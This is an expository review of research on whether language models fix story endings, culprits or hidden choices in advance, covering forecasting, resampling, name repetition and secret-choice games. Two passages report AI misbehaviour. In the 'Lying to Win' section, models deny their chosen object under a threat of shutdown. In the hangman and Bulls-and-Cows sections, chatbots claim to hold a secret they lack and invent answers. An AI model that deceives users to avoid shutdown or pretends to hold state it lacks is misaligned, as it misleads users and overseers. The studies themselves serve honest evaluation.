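The judge was weakest on guesses made after about two-thirds of the story, where the most striking result lies. For these guesses, agreement corrected for chance was 0.50 between people but only 0.27 between the judge and the human majority. The readers didn't assess any guesses about human-written fiction, so the judge may treat *New Yorker* endings differently. When the researchers repeated the measurement four times on the same stories, the average no-rates hardly changed, but this doesn't rule out a bias in the judge, which would recur every time.

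### Stories written from a plan

Sui and colleagues then tried to make models' stories less predictable. They had a model break a well-known story into seven scenes and note the technique behind each. The model adapted these into a detailed plan for a new story, covering what each scene should reveal or withhold and how the stakes rise, and then wrote the story from the plan.

On the same 32 prompts, this raised the late no-rate from 0.137 to 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.185 to 0.296 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.329 to 0.443 for GPT-5.2. When Sonnet planned from scratch, without first analyzing a well-known story, its late no-rate was 0.398, so the gain seems to come from writing a plan and following it.

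One prompt asked for a story about a famous actor who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. When Sonnet wrote without a plan, the owner invited the actor into the back room for tea about two-thirds of the way through. Their attraction was then clear, and the no-rate fell to 0.29. In the planned version, the two parted without acknowledging any attraction, and the owner was left correcting an error in her ledger. The no-rate stayed above 0.85 for the first 85% of the story.

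The planned stories call for caution in interpreting the no-rate. The model had each plan before it wrote the first sentence and could read it throughout. A detailed plan presumably leaves the model less freedom over the ending than a prompt alone, so the planned endings were probably fixed earlier. But they were harder to guess, because the forecaster saw only the story. An ending can therefore become harder for readers to predict even as it becomes more settled for the writer. The researchers did not test how much the endings would vary if the model wrote from the same plan several times. Even without a plan, the writer knew more than the forecaster because it had the prompt. The bookshop prompt, for example, specified a quiet, ambiguous final moment.

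The human verdicts raise some doubt about the size of the planning effect. Three of the six stories that people checked came from plans. By the judge's verdicts, the planned stories had an average no-rate of 0.69, and the other three had 0.67. The researchers then estimated the no-rates that human verdicts would have given, based on how often people had overturned the judge on the sampled guesses. The rate stayed at 0.67 for the unplanned stories but fell to 0.58 for the planned ones. The researchers suggest that the judge may reject guesses about planned stories because of small differences in detail. Three stories per group are too few to overturn the result from 32 prompts, but part of the gain could come from the judge.

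### A gullible reader and a know-it-all

Detective stories are convenient for separating hidden endings from undecided ones, because the outcome is a single name. The four-suspect mysteries suggested earlier as a test for probes come from *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories with Language Models* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) and a later, expanded version. Across the two versions, thirteen models wrote 25-paragraph mysteries. Each was meant to have a culprit and a distractor (an innocent character whom the clues make look guilty).

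The researchers describe several kinds of reader, each of whom assigns a probability to every suspect after each paragraph. The gullible reader takes the evidence at face value, so if the gardener has blood on his boots, this reader suspects him. To simulate this reader, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini estimate who was guilty as if the events were real, ignoring what a writer might want.

The know-it-all reader knows the generating model's distribution over continuations but can't foresee random draws. After paragraph $i$, it assigns suspect $y$ the probability $M_*(i)_y$. This is the $p(A = a \mid x)$ used to define fixation, with the culprit as the story element.

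The researchers estimated these probabilities by sampling. They stopped a story at a chosen paragraph and had the model that wrote it finish it 5 to 20 times, using the original prompts. A judge model named the culprit in each version, and the share of versions in which a suspect was guilty became that suspect's probability. The estimates are rough, especially for the three models that supplied only five continuations per stopping point, whose probabilities can only be multiples of 0.2.

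To define misdirection, Wagner and colleagues compare a reader $M$ with the know-it-all using cross-entropy:

$$H(M_*; M) = -\sum_y M_*(i)_y \log_2 M(i)_y.$$

A reader who knows nothing and gives each of four suspects a probability of 0.25 scores 2 bits. If the know-it-all is certain that the victim's niece did it and the gullible reader gives her only 0.1, the gullible reader scores about 3.3 bits, which is worse. The researchers prove that, when the clues are sufficient, a reader who interprets them nearly as well as the best possible detective can't be misled in this way. A mystery can therefore deceive its readers and still make sense afterwards only if they are clearly worse than that detective at interpreting the clues.

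### Misdirection, and clues that lead nowhere

The table shows how well each reader identified the culprit in stories by seven models. Scores are averages over the whole story, and a score of 1 means the reader was right throughout. The random guessing column is the know-it-all's score minus the study's solvability score. Its values are above 0.25, presumably because every reader gets credit once the story has revealed the culprit.

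| Writer | Random guessing | Gullible reader | Know-it-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, with reasoning | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Every model's stories except GPT-4o's misled the gullible reader into doing worse than chance. The know-it-all did much better than chance on some models' stories, but only slightly better on GPT-4o's and slightly worse on Llama-3.3-70B's. There are only ten stories per model, so small differences mean little.

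Llama-3.3-70B's stories are the most revealing. If the know-it-all can't name the culprit before the revelation, the model would have accused different people in different continuations, so the clues it had written did not determine its choice of culprit. The researchers call this kind of story a *deus ex machina*. The investigation goes on for pages without helping to solve the crime, and then a fingerprint or a camera recording turns up. They conclude that models succeed at misleading readers but generally fail to supply clues that make the solution coherent, though the Gemini-2.5 models did considerably better than GPT-4o.

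Twenty people also read some of the stories and guessed the culprit after each paragraph. They rated generated mysteries about as surprising as real Sherlock Holmes and Hercule Poirot stories (3.4 versus 3.3 out of 5) but much less fair (2.8 versus 3.9). Their guesses help show whether a culprit is hard to guess because the model hasn't settled on one or because readers can't see its choice in the text. On five stories by Gemini-2.5-flash with reasoning, the know-it-all scored 0.77 and people only 0.38, so the model had largely settled on the culprit but people couldn't tell who it was. On Llama-3.3-70B's ten stories, both scored about 0.47, so knowing the model's distribution would have helped readers little.

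The study also gives some idea of how early the culprit is settled. Wagner and colleagues counted the stories in which more than half of the sampled continuations already accused the eventual culprit, though a majority falls well short of showing that the culprit is fixed. Across all the models, their figures add up to 12 of 124 stories after the first paragraph, 31 after the third and 28 after the fifth. The eventual culprit therefore did not yet have a majority in about three-quarters of the stories a fifth of the way through. Gemini-3-flash was an exception, with a majority in seven of its ten stories after the third paragraph.

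These figures may depend on which prompt the models were given, and the two versions of the paper print different ones. The prompt in the earlier version lets the model choose the culprit, while the one in the later version names the culprit before every paragraph. If the models had been given the name both when writing the stories and when finishing them again, the know-it-all should have been right almost from the start. It wasn't, which suggests that the models used the earlier prompt. But if they were given the name only when writing the original stories, the culprit would have been fixed all along, and the know-it-all would have been uncertain because the name was missing from the prompt for finishing them.

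### The case of Edwin Drood

The researchers couldn't have Arthur Conan Doyle and Agatha Christie finish the same Holmes or Poirot story twenty times, so they used Gemini-1.5-flash as a stand-in. They treat these estimates with caution. The difficulty is more than practical, as they explain using *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, the novel Charles Dickens left unfinished when he died in 1870. Many writers have since tried to complete it and explain what happened to Drood.

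An author such as Dickens often plans an ending. If Dickens had one in mind, the mystery had a correct answer, which readers could not work out for certain from the published chapters but which a friend or a notebook might have revealed. A language model that stops halfway through a mystery leaves a probability distribution over endings. If the uncle is guilty in 99% of its continuations, he is the culprit for most purposes. If the continuations are split evenly between the uncle and the choirmaster, the model has no single solution to discover.

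Sampling from the writing model can rule out an early decision about the ending without any look inside the model, provided the set-up is the same as when it wrote the original. Any unstated intention recorded in the model's activations would also affect the continuations, because the activations depend only on the prompt and the text so far, and the model computes them again each time. If they favoured the uncle strongly enough to determine the ending, nearly all the continuations would accuse him. An even split therefore means that the activations contain at most a leaning towards accusing him.

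A model that reasons in writing before each paragraph could behave more like Dickens, because it could name the culprit in notes that the reader never sees. In this study, however, the researchers discarded each paragraph's reasoning before the model wrote the next one, so the model had no lasting notes.

### What a correct guess shows about the writer

For a given prefix $x$, let $q(a \mid x)$ be the share of a forecaster's guesses that predict ending $a$, and $p(a \mid x)$ the probability that the writing model goes on to produce it. The chance that a random guess turns out to be right is

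$$\sum_a q(a \mid x)\,p(a \mid x) \le \max_a p(a \mid x).$$

No forecaster can be right more often, on average, than the probability of the writer's most likely ending. A low no-rate across many stories is therefore evidence that the endings were largely settled. The ten leading models had a late no-rate of 0.215, so in the last fifth of their stories at least 78% of the probability lay, on average, on a single broad outcome. (This assumes that the judge's verdicts are right and that each guess picks out one outcome. A vague guess can match several.)

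The same reasoning doesn't show that the model had chosen the ending internally. The forecaster had no access to the writer's activations, so it must have relied on the story's text and general knowledge of how stories go. The writer could do the same when it reaches the last page, much as most models seem to look back at the previous line when they need a rhyme. This makes guessable endings a poor place to look for a hidden plan. The forecaster would be a demanding text-only baseline for a probe of endings, and the probe's results would be most interesting at points in the story where most of the forecaster's guesses fail.

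A high no-rate has more possible explanations. In the example of the two friends on the platform, 70 guesses predict a reconciliation and 30 a parting. One model might have them part in every continuation, and another in only half. If both happen to write the parting, the no-rate is 0.70 in both cases, although only the first model had settled the ending. Over many continuations, the second model's average no-rate would be 0.50, since half its stories would end in the reconciliation that most guesses predict. We can't tell which model wrote the story from one ending and a hundred guesses, but we could by having the writer finish it many more times.

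The forecaster is also usually a different model from the writer. In *Spoiler Alert*, Qwen models both made and judged the guesses, while the writers included Claude and GPT models. The researchers separated the roles so that the forecaster's preferences would not distort the results. But a different model may fail to guess an ending that the writer would reach every time, because it doesn't share the writer's habits. If their habits overlap, the forecaster may guess the ending more easily than a human reader would.

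*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) separates these two kinds of familiarity by measuring how predictable a story's words are to an unrelated model and how much more predictable they become to the writer's own model family after training. One could test forecasts of endings similarly, by comparing an unrelated model's guesses with the writer's own.

In the detective study, Wagner and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-flash as a forecaster, after telling it how the mysteries had been produced and showing it nine earlier stories by the model that wrote them. On the stories that people had also read, it scored 0.18 above the gullible reader, compared with 0.13 for people and 0.24 for the know-it-all. Knowing the writer's habits helped, but it closed less than half the gap between human readers and the writer's own distribution.

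## Writing the same story many times

Resampling directly measures whether a story could have ended differently, unlike forecasts by a separate model, such as those in *Spoiler Alert*. The model that wrote the story continues it many times from a chosen point, and researchers record how often an element comes out the same. Wagner and colleagues did this with their mysteries, using at most 20 continuations per stopping point. Larger samples can show more precisely when an ending becomes fixed. Sampling from the prompt alone also shows how much a model's separate stories have in common.

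### Tracing a reunion

Suppose a prompt asks for a story about two sisters who haven't spoken for years. A model writes 100 stories from it, and the sisters reunite in 40. A researcher keeps the first five sentences of one story, in which the elder sister finds a bundle of unposted letters. The model continues the story from there 100 times, and 70 of the continuations end in a reunion. By the tenth sentence of the original story, the elder sister has bought a train ticket, and 95 of 100 continuations from that point end in a reunion.

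Each share estimates $p(A = \text{reunion} \mid x)$, where $x$ is the text up to the cut. The entropy is 0.97 bits at the prompt, 0.88 after five sentences and 0.29 after ten. Most of the uncertainty therefore disappears between the fifth sentence and the tenth, even though the probability of a reunion rises more over the first five.

With $K$ continuations, the standard error of a share $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which is about 5 percentage points for the first figure and 2 for the last. Showing that an ending is fixed takes a large sample, because even if all 100 continuations ended in a reunion, the true probability could still be as low as 97%.

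One story's curve also says little about stories in general. If $x'$ is the prompt plus whatever five sentences the model happens to write next, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(A = a \mid x')\big] = p(A = a \mid x).$$

The probability of a reunion, averaged over all possible openings, is still 40%, so if some openings raise it to 70%, others must lower it below 40%. To learn how early in a story the ending usually becomes fixed, a researcher needs curves from many stories, chosen without regard to how they end.

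The answer also depends on what counts as the same outcome. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue a very short story by Franz Kafka 100 times. The narrator, lost on the way to the station, asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away, and none of the continuations resembled this. In 50 of them the policeman said to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery. The text seems to have settled that GPT-4's policeman would help, but not which route he would give.

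### Cost and temperature

Resampling is expensive. Ten stopping points with 100 continuations each require 1,000 continuations to study one story. Xu and colleagues' method, which compares every part of a story with 20 continuations from every earlier point, takes

$$n + K\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

calls to a model for a story in $n$ parts. For ten parts and $K = 20$, that is 910 calls, which Xu and colleagues priced at about $7 for a 500-word story. Most of the calls go on comparing texts, so it would be cheaper to track a single element such as the reunion.

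The results also depend on temperature, a setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities before the draw:

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 does not change the model's probabilities. At 0.5, a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 becomes 0.84 and 0.16, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. A low enough temperature can therefore make any ending look fixed, so a claim that an ending is fixed needs to state the temperature.

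The effect of temperature varies by model. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories that different models and people had written from the same prompts. For each story, a judge picked which of two others had the more similar narrative. One test used three versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, saved at successive stages of training. For the earliest version, which had only learned to imitate example responses, the judge chose the same model's other story 99.2% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 76.9% at temperature 1. Temperature made little difference for the two later versions, which had also trained on preferences between responses. Preference training probably concentrates the probabilities so heavily that a temperature of 1 adds little variety.

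### Single tokens that change the outcome

Bigelow and colleagues carried resampling down to individual tokens. GPT-3.5 first wrote one response. At each position they listed up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, put each in turn into the text, and sampled 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answer from every continuation. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$ at position $t$, the overall distribution at that position is

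$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}.$$

A statistical test then looked for positions where $o_t$ changed abruptly. This took about a million tokens per response, or $2, so the researchers analysed only about 30 responses per task. (They later found that 10 to 20 continuations would have given similar results.)

Some changes came at the words one would expect. One question asked about an American actress born on a certain date in 1972. The most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, where the response named Mia Sara and nearly all the probability moved to her. The original response came from greedy decoding, so this is a real example of the owl and rabbit problem, in which greedy decoding reaches an outcome that sampling would usually avoid. Other changes came at seemingly trivial tokens. In a maths problem about electricity, the most likely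 answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

| Task | Responses with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems | 30% |
| Maths word problems | 27% |
| Writing a story to one of two given endings | 7% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |

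Only one of the seven tasks involved stories. GPT-3.5 received the first sentence of a short story and two possible last sentences, and had to write a story that ended with one of them. The 7% figure corresponds to about two stories. The pairs of endings came from a reading test in which one ending fits the story and the other doesn't, so the prompt probably came close to determining the choice. The result doesn't show that endings are equally stable when a model has to invent them.

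A second measure seems to contradict the first. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of generating a whole response without drawing any token that would shift the outcome distribution by a large amount (about 42 percentage points when there are two endings). This chance averaged 0.27 for stories. The two measures can differ because the first is based on the text actually written, while the second also counts tokens the model could have chosen instead. But the second measure may partly reflect noise in samples of 30, since it was 0.20 for the coin task, where the outcome hardly moved in most responses. The researchers also weighted each continuation by its probability. Since sampling already favours probable continuations, this counts their probability twice and lets a few of them dominate the estimate.

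Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually hold an intention before they speak, while a language model may decide what to say as it goes. Someone who says "Billy woke up in a hole" when they meant "hotel" will correct the slip, but a model might go on to write a story about a hole. An abrupt change shows that the outcome wasn't fixed before that token. But the activations could still have favoured one outcome, as they presumably did for Robin Tunney, and the model could then have chosen a token that led to a different one.

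### Plots that recur

Xu and colleagues applied resampling to open-ended plots. They used 50 prompts from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, and 50 openings of television plot summaries from Wikipedia. Each had a human-written version, and GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-70B wrote their own. The researchers cut every story into segments of 50 or 30 words and sampled 20 continuations from the end of each segment. GPT-4 then judged whether a similar event to the one in a later segment $s_i$ occurred anywhere in a continuation $C_j^k$ from an earlier cut $j$, ignoring names and other small details. The echo rate is the share of continuations in which it did:

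$$p_{i,j} \approx \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} a(s_i, C_j^k),$$

where $a$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On 20 pairs of passages, these judgments correlated strongly with the average human verdict (0.85).

This is the reunion curve measured on real plots. In the models' stories, the echo rate rose as the prefix grew, so later events were more likely to recur when more of the story was already in place. When the models continued human-written stories, they only occasionally reproduced what the author had written, mostly near the beginning.

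The echo rates probably overstate fixation under ordinary sampling. The continuations were sampled at temperature 1, but only from the most probable tokens that together made up half the probability at each step, so unlikely turns of plot had less chance to appear. The models had written the original stories without this restriction.

Models also echo one another. When GPT-4 continued LLaMA-3's stories, it reproduced their events almost as often as LLaMA-3 did. The researchers measured this with a uniqueness score, an average of $-\log p_{i,j}$ that gives more weight to earlier cuts. Switching to GPT-4's continuations raised the score by 0.6 for television plots and 1.6 for Reddit prompts, while the gap between human and LLaMA-3 stories was more than 6. The size of the human–LLaMA-3 gap is somewhat arbitrary. An event echoed in one of 20 continuations scores about 3, while the highest scores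 in the paper are 13.82, which is what the formula gives if an echo rate of zero is replaced with one in a million. The gap therefore depends heavily on how many events never recurred in 20 continuations.

Models newer than GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 show a similar pattern. Thennal D K and Hatzel tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on 44 Reddit prompts. When their automatic judge compared a model's story with two others, one by a human and one by a model, it rated the human's as closer only 9% to 17% of the time. Among the large commercial models, even a human-written story usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that these models converge on an average narrative, which is close to many individual human stories but lacks the variety among them. These comparisons measure overall resemblance, so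 two similar stories may still end differently.

### Elias, Elara and the lighthouse

The bare prompt is the earliest point from which to resample. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model and three of the smaller commercial models, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model answered five versions of "Write a story" 1,000 times each.

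At least one of 11 words, all names, occupations or places, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and someone called Elias in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", which reveals the setting and the occupation before the first sentence.

Pooling the models understates how predictable each one is, because they tend to use different words. Gemini used "Elias" about 12 times as often per word as GPT or OLMo did, while GPT tended to use "Mara" and OLMo tended to use "Elara". Claude rarely used any of these names but mentioned lighthouses more often than the other models did.

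Human fiction doesn't explain these habits. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary books. Hamilton and Mimno also searched OLMo's public training data and found that only about 4% of the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of training contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the example responses to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage, reinforcement learning. A small amount of data may therefore have had a large effect, though the researchers don't establish how.

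*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, by Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), is the most detailed study of names. They generated 44,782 stories in four languages by asking 20 models for stories that included five given pictograms in order. Without any instruction about names, a model gave its most common name to 20.9% of its named characters on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced 75 characters called Elias in about 200 stories, and one version of Qwen 3.6 produced 74 called Elara. These counts include minor characters, so the figures for protagonists could differ.

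They also measured how often two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this probability is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The average was about 7%. Asking models to avoid clichéd names didn't help, and neither did letting them reason first. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common names, the top name's share fell to 7.9%, but new favourites emerged. Gemma 3 named 44 characters Hemlock.

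Models can also repeat names in pairs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models to invent experts and other characters. When asked for a pair, Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 60% of responses and Marcus Chen in 30%. Both appeared in 23%, only slightly more than the 18% expected if the names were independent. Across all nine Claude versions, the pair appeared about twice as often as independence would predict, though this estimate is rough because each version received only 30 prompts.

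A more detailed prompt can reduce the repetition. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that including an individual author's biography in a more complex prompt lowered the average similarity between AI-written texts from 0.682 to 0.580. The figures for "Write a story" may therefore not hold for more detailed requests.

### The base rate a probe must beat

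Suppose 60% of the heroines in a model's stories are called Elara. Someone who always guesses "Elara" is right 60% of the time without reading the prompt, the story or any activation. A linear probe, $\hat{y} = g(Wh_\ell + b)$, can learn to do the same by setting $W$ to zero and letting the constant $b$ favour Elara, so that its prediction doesn't depend on the activation $h_\ell$. A probe that scores 62% has therefore learned almost nothing from the activations, even if there are 20 possible names and random guessing would score 5%.

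In this example the name is predictable because of the model's weights, which are the same for every story, so it would be misleading to call this an early decision about a particular heroine. A probe has to beat the base rate even to show that the activation carries information about the current story.

Dong and colleagues dealt with the base rate by balancing their four animals. This makes the test fair, but the score no longer describes the model's ordinary output, in which one animal may be far more common than the rest. Jung and colleagues, who studied kinds of events, instead kept the natural frequencies and reported the base rate next to the score.

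The base rate has to come from the same version of the same model. When Brzozowski and Chung asked for a single expert, the name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses but only 6% of Sonnet 4.6's. The prompts should also be similar, since a request that includes an author's biography may produce different names from a bare "Write a story".

Later in a story, names and settings help predict each other. Almost half of Hamilton and Mimno's stories combined a name, an occupation and a place from a list of 61 common words. Once "Elias" is in the text, a probe may predict a lighthouse only because it detects the name. A fair test therefore compares the probe with a text-only predictor trained on many of the same model's stories, including what usually follows "Elias".

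Resampling can also show the best score a probe could achieve. For each test prefix, the continuations give an estimate of $\max_a p(a \mid x)$, the probability of the most likely outcome. The average over all test prefixes is the ceiling for any predictor that doesn't know the later random draws. Suppose the base rate is 45%, a text-only predictor scores 60%, a probe scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%. The probe has then used information in the activations that the text-only predictor missed. Another 10 points were predictable in principle but missed by the probe, and the last 20 depend on tokens the model has yet to draw. Jung and colleagues could estimate such a ceiling by resampling from the points where they saved activations. Where the text-only predictor already reaches the ceiling, no probe can predict the outcome more accurately.

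## Games in which the model must keep an unwritten choice

A chatbot hosting a game of hangman usually says it has thought of a word and prints a row of blanks, but the word appears nowhere in the conversation. The model is in a similar position when it writes the clues of a mystery before naming the culprit. Games are easier to study than mysteries because the rules determine which answers fit each secret, and researchers can stop the game at any point and ask the model for the secret.

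### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot answering the questions makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, without first picking an object. Suppose it has answered that the object is alive, can fly and is smaller than a cat. It could still name a sparrow, a bat or a moth. Shanahan and colleagues describe these objects as being "in superposition", with each new answer ruling some of them out. If the user gives up, the model names one that remains.

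They suggest a simple test called resampling from a late prefix, in which the model generates its last reply again. If it names a sparrow the first time and a moth the second, it had not settled on the sparrow when the game began. They expect the object to change sometimes but report no counts. They also note that the model could easily avoid the problem by recording the object in a hidden monologue, or in code in the visible conversation.

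### Asking about every number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran a related test on 17 models. They asked each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. After a fixed reply confirming that it had done so, they asked whether the number was 1, and in separate runs whether it was 2, 3 and so on, with 200 runs per question. A player who picks a number and answers honestly says yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so

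$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{asked about } i) = 1.$$

The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, which means they answered no to nearly every number. The models answered yes most often to 7.

A sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model has chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 on this test, but 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished only 13.5% of games without doing so. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden choice. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Many of the contradictions therefore probably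 come from faulty comparisons.

### Splitting a game of hangman

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) found a better way to check for a hidden choice. Four open reasoning models hosted the game while a program guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed word, and all fitted the game so far. To pass, a model had to confirm the revealed word and deny the other four.

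In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms. The table shows the percentage of games each model passed in each condition, out of 50. For the "conversation only" columns, the researchers deleted the model's private reasoning after every turn.

| Model | Hangman, conversation only | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, conversation only | Illness, reasoning kept |
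|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

The models scored high in hangman when their reasoning was kept, which shows that they can answer the final questions properly when they can read their own word. When they could not read it, some failed by denying every candidate, while others confirmed several or confirmed a word other than the one they had revealed. Qwen3-32B often gave away the illness in the visible conversation, which also counted as a failure.

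A short private note worked about as well as the full reasoning. When the system had the model rewrite the note every turn, the model passed 76% to 100% of the hangman games. With four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve material from the conversation, no model passed more than 14%. These systems saved details such as the rules and the guessed letters, but they couldn't save the word because it had never appeared in the conversation.

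Baldelli and colleagues also tried hangman on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in November 2025. All three played the game and didn't disclose that they had no stored word until they were challenged. Gemini displayed a summary of its reasoning, which showed it choosing GALAXY in the first turn. In the second turn, it answered that the word had no A, because its reasoning was now using the word JUNGLE.

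### Parallel worlds

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) used similar branches to test whether models would deny their choice under pressure. Each model chose an object from a short list, such as a spoon, a fork and a knife, and answered some general questions. The researchers then copied the conversation once for each object and asked in each copy whether the model had chosen that object. They called a game deceptive if the model answered no in every copy.

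Some prompts added that the model would lose if the user got a yes, and some also threatened it with immediate shutdown if it lost.

| Model | No threat | Losing | Losing and shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

The model's choice in this experiment was written down, because the rules required it to name its selected object in every reply and each copy of the conversation included the earlier replies. The experiment therefore tests honesty, by checking whether a model will deny a choice it has already written.

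Even the denials under threat may not all be lies about one fixed object. In each copy, the model named its object only after reading the question, so it could have switched to the fork when asked about the spoon. Comparing the objects named in the different copies could check this.

### Five number games with ChatGPT

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) report a November 2026 test of ChatGPT's voice mode on Bulls-and-Cows. The host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. There are only 27,216 possible numbers, so a program can work out which ones remain after each answer.

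ChatGPT claimed to have a number in all five games. In every game, its answers had ruled out all possible numbers by some point between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The program guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that just two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT invented one in four games, and each contradicted most of the answers it had given. In the other game, it said it had forgotten.

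The study covers only five games, all played in Turkish on one account on one day. The experimenter also typed in the spoken answers by hand, although the transcripts are public. Five failures in five games suggest that the problem is common in this product, but they can't show how common it is in other products or with other secrets.

Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host who has no secret number. At each turn, the host picks a random number that fits all the earlier answers and scores the guess against it. This host never contradicts itself, and its games follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest host. In the simulations, both kinds of game took 5.92 guesses on average. Consistent answers are therefore no evidence that the host chose a number in advance. A mystery writer could likewise leave several suspects open until the last chapter, and readers could not tell.

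It is hard to play these games without contradicting an earlier answer. A simulated host that respected its earlier answers on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games. A host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games.

### What persists between turns

A choice the model never writes down could still persist between turns. At each turn, a chat program gives the model the conversation so far, and the model's weights don't change during the game. As long as the earlier text stays the same, the model therefore recomputes the same activations for it. (Servers often cache intermediate results instead, which saves work but adds no information.) If the activations at the word "Ready" encoded the number 8, they would encode it again on every later turn, and the model could retrieve it through attention. Gemma-3-27B does something similar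 within a couplet when it stores a rhyme at the line break.

Many chat programs delete a model's private reasoning between turns. The model then recomputes the activations of its visible reply without that reasoning, so they differ from the activations it computed when writing the reply. After Gemini's reasoning about GALAXY was deleted, the row of blanks preserved at most the word's length of six letters, which also fits JUNGLE.

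Kocakir and Ugurdag report that OpenAI lets developers keep a model's reasoning between turns and that newer Claude models keep it by default. A secret choice can then remain available in later turns, but only if the model wrote it in its reasoning.

### Does being "stateless" explain the failures?

A common explanation is that the model is stateless, meaning it has no memory apart from the text and so can't hold an unwritten choice. Baldelli and colleagues formalize this argument. Let $\pi(y \mid H, x)$ be the probability that the model gives reply $y$ after conversation $H$ and guess $x$. Suppose "planet" and "puzzle" both fit the conversation and the player guesses the letter N. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret, but $\pi$ is the same either way, so the model can't be reliably right in both cases.

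The proof assumes that the secret could be either word while the conversation stays the same. It therefore doesn't apply to a model that always chooses "planet" after a given opening. Such a model could answer every guess correctly, even though the conversation alone wouldn't reveal the word. A stateless model can't keep a hidden choice that varies between games with identical text, but it could still keep one that the text determines.

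The version of GPT-4o that scored 1.085 sometimes came close to behaving this way. With the temperature at 0.1 and a range of 1 to 10, it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of runs, to 6 in 8.5%, and almost never to any other number. A model with no memory beyond the text would answer like this if it nearly always "thought of" 7.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested more directly whether models make such a choice. He showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text, and so the same activations, up to that point, but when he asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. Any bias in the activations towards one option was therefore too weak to determine the answer.

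The models reliably kept a choice once it was in the text. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, they gave 8 about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random and added the pick to the conversation, the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of cases.

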